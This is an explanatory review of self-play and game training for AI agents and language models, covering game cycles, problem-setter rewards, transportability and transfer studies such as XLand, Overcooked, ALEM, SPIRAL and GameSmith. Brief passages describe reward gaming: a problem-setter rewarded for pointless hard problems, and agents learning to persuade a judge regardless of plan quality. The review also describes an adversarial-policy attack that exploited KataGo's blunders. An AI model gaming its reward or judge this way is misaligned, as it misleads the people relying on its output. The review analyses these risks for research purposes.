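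"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" describes a game's strategies as filling the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, so strategies near the top generally beat those near the bottom. Width represents the variety of strategies at a similar level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends because there are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

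The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues imagine players who use their early moves to signal who they are, then win or lose on purpose depending on whom they are facing. If each player can send n bits of information before the result is settled, about 2ⁿ such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses among themselves, including a single cycle that contains them all. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People would hardly ever play this way, but there are far too many cycles for a learning algorithm to handle them all.

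Training against a varied population solves this problem. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into "Nash clusters". The top cluster contains the strategies used in the equilibrium of the whole game. Removing those strategies and finding the equilibrium of the remaining game gives the next cluster, and so on. They prove that if a population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats every member must come from a higher cluster.

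"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also reports simulations of learning on about 1,000 sampled players per game, mostly search programs of varying strength. Small populations cycled through strategies, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost all the games people play for fun. But in the Disc game, an artificial game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Blotto, another game designed for theorists, players need to mix more and more strategies as they improve, so the shape never narrows.

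People tend to keep playing games in which practice makes them better, so popular games are selected for this property in a way that jobs are not. A contest between spammers and spam-filter designers, for example, might look more like the Disc game than like chess, with each side's new trick working until the other side adapts and neither getting closer to a best strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues' analysis doesn't apply to most work, because it covers only symmetric two-player zero-sum games.

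"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that an agent that begins with good prior knowledge, for instance from imitating skilled players, starts at a skill level where fewer strategies beat each other in cycles. Training on human text may give a language model a similar head start, in which case it would need to train against fewer kinds of opponent.

### Whether a checker or a varied population can replace the opponent

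Brown also objects that when a task has no natural opponent, it is unclear what an added one should do. In mathematics, for example, one model could set problems for another and be rewarded when the other fails. Brown worries that the problem-setter could just ask for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard for a language model but not a skill worth training. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) sets up a similar contest between a "Challenger", which writes instructions, and a "Solver", which follows them.

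An automatic checker solves only part of this problem. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a program checks each answer by running Python code or verifying a formal proof. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, a common reward for the problem-setter is 1 − s, provided at least one attempt succeeds and one fails. This rules out impossible problems, but not pointless ones. If the solver gets a long multiplication right once in eight attempts, the problem-setter gets a reward of 0.875, the same as for an instructive problem of equal difficulty. *CompassPlay* therefore changes the reward to account for where a problem moves the solver. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes another approach, a "data gate" that decides which problems enter the solver's training.

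A checker also doesn't supply new material. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a method in which a problem-setter and a solver start as copies of the same language model, stopped improving after a few rounds. A later method called PasoDoble, which drew on existing text, kept improving past that point. In a thought experiment by Wei and colleagues, a person who can learn only by running Python programs could master the language but would never discover most of what real software projects contain.

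Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has placed more emphasis on the opponents themselves. The LessWrong forum post *an observation on self play* reproduces his earlier argument that a group of children, or of superintelligent systems, will always find one another challenging. In a 2025 interview, summarised in Web Directions' *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he also discusses self-play as a way to encourage different approaches among AI systems.

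In the spinning-top results, a varied population helped agents escape cycles, but winning those games already showed which strategy was better. If ten agents propose ten plans for a city's water supply, the variety makes it more likely that one of the plans is good, but it doesn't show which one. Many open-ended tasks have no way to check. If the agents have to persuade a judge instead, they may learn to be persuasive rather than to plan well.

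Brown doesn't think training requires an exact score. He cites Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from online sources, as proof that models can succeed where success is hard to verify. The tool is evidence that training can work without an easy check, but Brown is describing his own employer's product and mentions its popularity without giving a measurement. It also doesn't show that self-play can work under those conditions, since he doesn't say that OpenAI trained it that way.

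### How much practice the target allows

Baker and colleagues' agents needed 132.3 million rounds to reach the ramp defence, and their computers ran more than a thousand rounds a second. Real work is slower. Suppose one coding episode, in which an agent reads some code, edits it and runs the tests, takes ten minutes. The same number of episodes would take about 2,500 years one after another, or about three months with 10,000 copies of the agent working in parallel. That would be expensive, but a large AI company could conceivably do it.

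Parallel copies help much less with slow experiments. If each episode were a laboratory experiment lasting a month, 10,000 laboratories would need about 1,100 years. Brown makes a similar point about AI research, where people often have to see one set of results before they can choose the next experiments. He thinks waiting for results could be a serious bottleneck in drug discovery, since finding out whether a drug extends human life takes a long time however fast the model is.

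These figures assume that the agent starts from nothing, as the 2019 agents did. A pretrained model can need far fewer games. SPIRAL, a method for training language models on simple two-player games, used 51,200. That many ten-minute coding episodes would take about a year one at a time, or less than an hour on 10,000 copies running in parallel. For short software tasks, practice time would then hardly be a constraint, and the quality of the tests would matter more. The same number of month-long experiments would take about five months, but that would require 10,000 laboratories. SPIRAL's games were also short and had clear winners, so a harder task may need many more episodes.

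### Reweighting a result for a different mix of tasks

Suppose the comparison shows that a target meets the conditions only in part. Pearl and Bareinboim give a way to calculate what a result would then be worth. Their example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York has an older population, so the average effect there will differ. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, New York needs no new trial, because the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

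P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. do(x) means that the experimenters assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it. The asterisk marks New York. The average effect is the result with the treatment minus the result without it.

An invented example shows how this applies to agents. Suppose game training raises a language model's score by 12 points on tasks that tests can check and lowers it by 2 points on other tasks. In a benchmark where 90% of tasks are checkable, the average gain is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 2 = 10.6 points. In a company where only 30% are checkable, it is

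0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (−2) = 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2 points.

The company can expect about a fifth of the advertised gain. If fewer than a seventh of its tasks were checkable, it could expect a loss.

The calculation assumes that the gain within each group is the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail by replacing age with language skills, which are only a proxy for age. New Yorkers may be older than Los Angeles residents with the same language skills, and so may respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, having tests may just be a sign that a software project is small and tidy. If the training helps because projects are small rather than because they have tests, a company with large, well-tested projects won't gain the 12 points.

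Game-trained agents may also change the company's mix of tasks. If they write more tests, some tasks that nobody could check before will become checkable. The formula above takes its weights from the mix before the agents arrive, but in this case it should use the mix afterward.

Pearl and Bareinboim use a "selection diagram" to show which variables influence which others and to mark every mechanism that may differ between source and target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) provides a procedure that takes such a diagram and finds a correct formula for applying the source's results to the target, whenever one exists. If every mechanism may differ, the source experiment gives no information about the target. Going from simulated boxes to a software company is roughly this case, since the agents, their actions and the measure of success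 all differ.

Reweighting also cannot fill in cases that the source never contained. Suppose a fifth of the company's work consists of talking to users about what they need, which neither the games nor the benchmark included. The rest of the work keeps its 30/70 split, so checkable tasks make up 24% of the total and other familiar tasks 56%. The average gain is then

0.24 × 12 + 0.56 × (−2) + 0.2 × u = 1.76 + 0.2u,

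where u is the unknown effect on talking to users. If game training makes the agents more combative and u is −10, the company loses 0.24 points overall. If u is +10, it gains 3.76. More games of the same kind would not narrow this range, but a trial on conversations with users would.

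## Testing game-trained agents with new worlds, partners and opponents

The weakest form of the skill claim is that an agent keeps its abilities when something inside the game changes. Researchers have tested this by changing the world the agent acts in, the partners it works with and the opponents it faces. Each of these changes is much smaller than the move from a game to a software project, so an agent that can't handle them is unlikely to handle that move. The agents from 2017 to 2023 are now outdated, since most of them were networks trained from scratch in one simulated world. The tests designed for them are still useful, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have changed some of the conclusions.

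### New worlds

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained agents with simulated bodies to wrestle. An agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. The researchers then removed the opponent and pushed the wrestler with a simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. For comparison, they did the same to an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed upright and inside the ring for 372 steps on average, and the walker for 179. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95.

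The wrestler's skill carried over to withstanding wind, but the two tasks are similar because both involve being pushed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The walker had learned to move forward rather than hold its ground, which may have put it at a disadvantage because leaving the ring ended the episode. A matched control would have been an agent trained alone to stay standing under random pushes.

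DeepMind's XLand project varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator of 3D worlds and games in which each player's goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a pyramid. A player earns a reward for every step on which it meets its goal. The generator can produce a simple hide-and-seek game from one condition per player. The researchers tested their final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

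The agent got some reward on 95% of these tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a person. But a task counted toward the 95% if the agent was rewarded on just one step out of 900. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level, which was based on the best mixture of earlier trained agents rather than perfect play.

The agent's failures on a set of 42 hand-written tasks are more informative. It once reached a high platform by throwing a slab that happened to land against the edge, freezing it in place and walking up it, but it never scored on tasks that required several ramps. When it had to cross a chasm, it fell in and stayed there. None of its training worlds had contained a pit without an exit. It also couldn't lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor.

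Half an hour of further training, or 100 million steps, taught the agent an easy version of this last task. Across a range of the handwritten tasks, the same amount of training raised its reward from 39% to 77% of the maximum possible. A new network trained for 100 million steps reached about 9%. This is a much better result than in hide-and-seek, where experienced hiders had no advantage when they retrained to build shelters. The wider range of games is a plausible reason. But the new network had no earlier practice, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the agent's advantage came from variety, competition or simply more training.

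In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a later DeepMind agent, AdA, had several attempts at each unfamiliar task. It remembered its earlier attempts, but its network no longer changed. Many tasks had hidden rules about what happened when two objects touched, so AdA had to experiment. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. This version of AdA had trained entirely alone, so its ability to work out new tasks cannot have come from co-adaptation.

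AdA also improved about as quickly as people did on 30 handwritten tasks, although the people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. One task that people solved but AdA didn't required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training. Like the chasm, this suggests that even billions of generated tasks leave gaps where an agent can fail badly.

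A second version of AdA also trained on cooperative tasks. The researchers tested it with a copy of itself and with a partner that moved at random, using 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies did much better than AdA with the random partner, and the researchers take this as a sign that the copies divided the work. That may be right, but a random partner can also get in the way, which would widen the gap. And because a copy is so familiar a partner, the test doesn't show how well AdA would work with a competent but unfamiliar one.

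### New partners

Agents trained by self-play can struggle with unfamiliar partners, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed in a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, and both score when either of them serves a soup. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. The same pattern appeared when the partners were real people, though less strongly.

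*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works less well in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Two partners who have found a way to cooperate have no reason to try another. For example, if both always walk clockwise around a counter, neither learns what to do when someone comes the other way.

An obvious fix is to train with many partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with a pool of separately trained partners, some of them saved early in training to stand in for beginners. But these partners all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the pool makes it. When a person decides to cook tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. CoMeDi instead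 trains partners to follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a user study in which an agent trained this way was the only one with which people scored higher than they did with an expert human partner, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.045) and came from one kitchen.

Another repair is to keep the agent close to human habits while it learns. Diplomacy, the negotiation game in which Brown's poker methods failed, needs something like this even when the players cannot talk. An agent that learns this version without human games, as in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), has no way of knowing which conventions people follow. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) adds human play as an anchor. In a common form of this idea, the agent chooses action a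 with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people choose the action, u(a) is the payoff the agent expects from it, and λ sets how strongly human habits count.

In the example of two programmers choosing a data format, suppose an agent has learned from its copies that format A has a payoff of 2 and format B has a payoff of 1, while 80% of people use B. With λ = 1, the agent chooses B about 60% of the time. With λ = 0.5, expected payoff counts for more, and the agent chooses A about 65% of the time. Someone has to set λ and supply the record of what people do. Such records exist for Diplomacy, and Meta's Cicero, which played the full game with negotiation in English in 2022, also learned from human games. A newly formed team of people and coding agents may have no settled habits to record.

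Jha and colleagues kept a single self-play partner and varied the kitchen. Their generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. They trained each agent for 3 billion steps, then tested it with agents from separate training runs. FCP scored zero in all 100 new kitchens, as did E3T, a leading method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. Both methods' agents had trained in only one kitchen, and Jha and colleagues think they had learned specific movements, such as going to the third square from the left, instead of how to make soup. Agents trained across many kitchens could cook in the new ones. They also worked better with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, which they had not trained in.

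Results were mixed when eighty people played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The many-kitchens agent scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in those kitchens. People still preferred the many-kitchens agent and bumped into it less often. Jha and colleagues suspect that getting out of people's way lowers the score. An employer might well accept a lower score for that reason, but E3T would rank first in a test that recorded only the score.

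Follow-up work shows that training in varied worlds does not always prepare agents for new partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with many goal positions could handle new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. The paper's method, CECP, first trains a pool of partners across many worlds, then trains another agent with that pool across many worlds. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, agents trained only on varied worlds scored about half as much as CECP agents.

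In the two Overcooked kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used, 73 people scored higher with CECP than with any of five other methods. E3T, the highest scorer in that earlier study, was not one of the five, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat it.

### New opponents

In competitive games, too, an agent can become too used to the players it trains with. Bansal and colleagues trained humanoid wrestlers against versions of their opponents from different stages of training, then matched the wrestlers against one another. Those that had faced only the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their games on average, compared with 63% for those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training. For four-legged bodies, sampling versions from the whole of training worked best. Training several wrestlers together as a pool also made the humanoids stronger against unfamiliar opponents,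 but it helped the four-legged ones little.

Go provides a much more dramatic case, because the agents tested play better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn to beat superhuman programs the same way, without a computer's help.

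Leaving draws aside, an equilibrium policy that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against these attackers, so it was far from an equilibrium even though self-play had made it superhuman.

Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Their attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. A tournament among the best programs might therefore never have exposed the problem, since they shared it. An opponent trained to find weaknesses did expose it, much as the professional testers in capture the flag looked for weaknesses by studying the agents' favourite routes. For a coding agent that has to withstand hackers, a test against such an opponent would be more informative than more games against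 copies of itself.

### What variety in training can do

In most of these experiments, varied training helped when the test changed the same thing that had varied in training. FCP had trained with many partners but in only one kitchen, and it failed in new kitchens. In the foraging game, agents that had trained with many goal positions but only one partner had trouble with new partners. Jha and colleagues' results in Overcooked are the exception, because training in varied kitchens also improved play with new partners. Perhaps many conventions work in only some kitchens, so an agent trained in many kitchens cannot rely on them. In the foraging game, by contrast, a rule for picking one of two goals could work wherever the goals are.

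The amount of variety also matters. AdA scored higher after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the larger network gained more. But too much variety at the start can prevent learning. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents to take penalty kicks. The agents learned to kick from only one spot when the ball was always placed there, and didn't learn to kick at all when the ball and the players were placed at random from the beginning. The researchers solved this by starting with small variations and gradually increasing them. Similarly, in XLand, performance on the tasks the agent found hard fell by about 65% when tasks weren't chosen to suit its current ability.

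A developer cannot judge an agent by the diversity of its training partners alone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means that they all acted alike. CoMeDi's pool averaged 0.429 and CECP's 0.299, yet people did better with CECP. CECP also had varied kitchens and the prediction task, so this doesn't show that varied partners are unimportant.

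Tests need variety too. Testing an agent with partners from separate training runs is better than testing it with copies of itself, but it can still give a false positive. Suppose six runs all produce agents that walk clockwise. All 15 pairs will work perfectly, but every agent may still block a person who walks counterclockwise. Jha and colleagues guarded against this by also pairing agents trained with different methods. Using different methods wouldn't have been enough in Go, where different programs had the same weakness.

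### Language models in an unfamiliar team game

Language models have much broader training than any of these agents, so they might cope better with new worlds and partners. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tests this with ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three explore, trade, build and fight. Some jobs require two or three agents to act at the same moment, while others require one agent to start and another to finish within a short time. These requirements change from game to game, so a team cannot memorise a routine. Each agent is a warrior, a forager or a miner. Agents can attempt jobs that belong to another role, but on the hardest setting these attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

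The researchers tested 13 models in teams of identical copies. The models received the rules as text and could send messages and keep notes, but had no training in the game. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents in ALEM for a billion steps, and three of the researchers also played the game. The table gives scores on the hardest setting as percentages of the maximum possible reward, calculated separately for each column.

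| Team | Basic tasks | Coordination tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Gemini had no practice but did as well as agents trained for a billion steps. On the easiest setting, the trained agents scored higher, with 21.4% overall against Gemini's 18.1%. The human score comes from one session that covered only 455 of 10,000 possible steps, so people could probably do better, although these players had helped create the game. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

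Models that played well alone did not always coordinate well. GPT-5.4 came second on basic tasks but scored lower on coordination than Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, which scored 9.5%. When the researchers prevented Gemini's agents from communicating, their coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while their score on basic tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Results from games without conversation, such as the capture-the-flag tournament, may therefore be a poor guide to how teams that can talk will perform.

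Tessera and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on what they had read about Craftax, the game on which ALEM builds. Knowledge of Craftax was not enough for Gemma 4 31B, which scored only 0.7% on coordination when it had the full Craftax rules but no explanation of ALEM's coordination rules, compared with 8.8% when it had both the explanation and cues during play.

The researchers then mixed different models in one team. All six mixed teams did worse at coordination than the average of the same models playing with copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six did slightly better on basic tasks. The drop in coordination resembles the early Overcooked results, but here the copies had never practised together, so they cannot have developed private conventions in training. Perhaps copies of one model tend to make the same assumptions about who should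 do what and when.

Six teams is a small sample, and the assignment of roles also affected the scores. One team, made up of Gemini and two Gemma models, scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior. When the three models swapped roles and Gemini became the miner, the score rose to 8.6%, still below the 11.9% that these models averaged when each was teamed with copies of itself.

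## Testing whether language models trained on games improve at other work

The language models that played ALEM had no practice in it. In other experiments, researchers had small language models play thousands of games against copies of themselves, then tested them on mathematics, science and logic questions. This requires skills to carry over much further than to a new kitchen or a new partner, because the questions involve no opponent and no moves. Scores rose, sometimes by ten percentage points. But the games also gave the models practice at reasoning in writing before answering, so higher scores don't by themselves show that competition helped.

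### How SPIRAL trains one model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three short text games. The first two are noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, which is played with only a jack, a queen and a king. In the third, two players hold goods such as wood and gold, value them differently and offer each other swaps. Bargaining is normally general-sum, but this game has a winner and a loser, so players get no reward just for making a swap that benefits them both.

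The same model plays both sides in turn. Before each move, a program describes the position and tells the model which player it is. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which the program carries out. When the game ends, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. As in hide-and-seek, training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever turned out better than expected.

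What counts as expected depends on the seat, because the player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average, or baseline, for each seat in each game. If R is the result and b the baseline for that seat, the update is

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and the learning signal is A = R − b,

where α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A single average for both seats would be 0, since each win is also a loss, and the model would get too much credit for wins it owed to moving first.

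Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

### Which models improved

Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two that also cover other subjects. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

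| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have little training in following instructions. They gained 8.0 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0. The DeepSeek model, which already had training in reasoning, gained 1.4.

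The game results suggest one reason for this difference. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its noughts-and-crosses games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. The base model won 0.2% of its games at a dice game that none of the models trained on, but it won at least 97.6% after training on any one of SPIRAL's three games. A model that does worse than random play is probably failing to give legal moves in a usable form, rather than using a bad strategy. Some of the gain on exams may likewise come from learning to give answers in a usable form.

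Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.4 points to 43.4, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from training on all three games. A natural explanation is that the base model could already do much of the competition mathematics, and that practice on the game taught it to work through a problem and state an answer. A game with three cards seems unlikely to contain most of what a model needs for that mathematics.

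Liu and colleagues argue that models learn specific habits of reasoning from games. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three habits in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The habits appear in both places, but working through cases can be learned without playing poker. To show that the games were responsible, the researchers would have to compare these solutions with those of a model trained on something else.

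A model can also use a habit incorrectly. In one example offered as evidence of transfer, the model averages A + BC + DEF over all the ways of assigning six given numbers to the letters. It calculates the average of BC by multiplying the average of B by the average of C, which is wrong because B and C cannot both be the same one of the six numbers. If there were only two numbers, 1 and −1, B and C would each average 0, but their product would always be −1.

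### Whether the opponent has to improve

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the opponent improves, by training models against fixed opponents. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model learned at first, then levelled off and ended up below the self-play model. They conclude that a model can exploit a fixed opponent's habits, whereas a copy of itself remains a challenge.

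The win rates Liu and colleagues offer as evidence are ambiguous. The model won none of its games against Gemini at step 16 of training, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. They interpret this rise as exploitation, but a model that was really getting better at the games would show the same rise. The self-play model won 51% to 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which is consistent with either slow, steady progress or very little progress.

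Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *MARSHAL*, using a version of Qwen3-4B that already reasons before answering. One model learned noughts and crosses against a fixed search program. It became better at that game than a self-play model, scoring 88.0 out of 100 against 75.3 when it moved first, though the test opponents included the program it had trained against. It did worse than the self-play model at Connect Four, a larger game, and at Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Another model learned Kuhn poker against an equilibrium player and scored zero in every other game, including a larger form of poker.

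An equilibrium player may be a poor training partner for poker, because several ways of playing do equally well against it and the learner gets little guidance on which to choose. Yuan and colleagues also compared these models trained against fixed opponents only on games. The evidence that an improving opponent is better for exam performance therefore comes only from SPIRAL.

### Comparing games with other reasoning practice

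*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more direct test. The method begins with distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on the recorded outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher, again Qwen3-32B, played both sides of many games, and the student learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves. This stage involves no co-adaptation, because the teacher stays fixed while the student trains only on recorded games.

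Most of the games were new. GPT-5, a language model, wrote their rules and coded them within fixed templates based on SPIRAL's three games. In one new game, completing a line loses. In another, each poker hand's total is divided by a fixed number, and the hand with the largest remainder wins. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected games where the two versions behaved differently. This was the only check that caught planted errors that swapped the winner and the loser. Of 80 proposed games, 26 passed every stage, and together with SPIRAL's three they made 29 families, each with several variants.

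Li and colleagues trained separate copies of each small model on different material from the same teacher. Each copy received the same number of tokens, the small pieces into which language models divide text. The non-game material was logic problems, questions about spatial arrangements and competition mathematics, and included only solutions that reached the right answer. Another control used only the moves from the new games, with all the reasoning deleted. The table gives average scores over 13 benchmarks. In the last column, the model trained on new games also played against itself in a second stage.

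| Model | Before training | Moves without reasoning | Non-game reasoning | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

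On Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation from the new games added 17.0 points and distillation from non-game reasoning added 15.3, so about nine tenths of the gain was available without games. SPIRAL's three games did about as well as the non-game material.

The new games' lead of 1.7 points came mainly from mathematics, where training on them led to a score of 45.7, compared with 40.6 for the non-game material. This is surprising because 43% of the non-game material was competition mathematics and the games contained no mathematics problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the card and trading games helped because players had to do arithmetic to score their hands and goods. Training on the non-game material led to slightly better results on the questions about logic and spatial arrangements, which resemble the games more closely.

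Mistral-Nemo is the clear exception, so a developer can't assume that games will be better practice than ordinary problems for a particular model. Training it on non-game reasoning beat training it on the new games by 5.8 points, and SPIRAL's games left it slightly worse than before. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 32.2 to 20.1 after training on the new games. Its teacher came from a different model family, but that alone probably doesn't explain the result, because GLM-4 also belongs to a different family from the teacher and did well with games.

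In the control, training on the moves without reasoning did not help. Much of the benefit could still have come from learning how to present an answer, because the control also taught the model to answer without thinking, which could have hidden any gain from learning the format. A fairer test would teach the answer format but leave the model's own reasoning in place.

With the number of game records held constant, training on more families of games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score, from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents trained in varied worlds cope better with new ones, although here a teacher played the varied games and the student never faced an opponent. With all 29 families, adding records raised the score from 57.0 to 62.3 at about 1,000 records, after which it stayed flat.

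### How much self-play added

In the second stage, the distilled Qwen3-4B-Base model played the new games against itself, and its score rose 2.4 points, from 62.5 to 64.9. Imitating the larger teacher had already added 17.0 points, for a total gain of 19.4. The other three models gained 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points from self-play.

The gain also depended on how the training estimated an expected result. SPIRAL's running averages work less well with hundreds of game variants, because each variant comes up only a few times. The GameSmith method, called CRAB, combines two estimates. If K other plays of the same game from the same seat have an average result of y, and m is a prediction from the game's rules and size, the baseline is

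b = (Ky + κm) / (K + κ).

The researchers played each sampled game five times, so K was usually 4. They also set κ to 4, which gives equal weight to the average of the other plays and the prediction. If the other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also accounts for how good the current position is. With the same games and the same distilled starting model, SPIRAL's estimator added only 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and made Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4 slightly worse.

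Even the 2.4 points are uncertain. Li and colleagues ran two versions of CRAB that should have performed almost identically, and their scores differed by 1.6 points at step 20, 1.7 at step 40 and 0.1 at step 60. The self-play scores also seem to come from each run's best checkpoint, whereas the distilled models were always the final checkpoints. Picking the best of several checkpoints tends to make a gain look larger, which could easily account for 0.3 points.

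This split between distillation and self-play doesn't apply to SPIRAL, which had no distillation stage and got its whole 10.5-point gain from self-play. The two kinds of training may teach much the same thing, in which case whichever comes first will produce most of the gain. If the researchers had started with self-play and distilled the teacher's games afterwards, self-play might have accounted for much more of the 19.4 points.

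### Rewarding reasoning that sounds general

Winning a game doesn't show whether the player reasoned in a way that would be useful elsewhere. In April 2026, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, added a judge to SPIRAL. GPT-4 read records of the games and gave each a score φ, from 0 to 1, for how general the reasoning was. "The king usually wins, so bet" would score low, and working out the expected value of each option would score high. A second score ψ, from −1 to 1, measured whether the reasoning developed during the game. The learning signal became

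A′ = Aφ + 0.2ψ,

where A is SPIRAL's original signal. A win worth 0.6 with φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1 would count as 0.5. The formula has an odd effect on lost games. General reasoning in a loss keeps the full penalty, while reasoning that only makes sense in that game gets little or none.

On the same eight benchmarks as SPIRAL, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.1 before training and 43.3 after Stratagem. When Feng and colleagues trained the same model with SPIRAL's published code, it averaged 37.5. This gain of 4.4 points is less than half the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported. About half of the 4.4-point gain came from one benchmark, and the score on another fell from 50% to 45%. The original figure may still be right, since the two groups used different hardware and may have used different settings, but people who use the published code can't count on gaining ten points.

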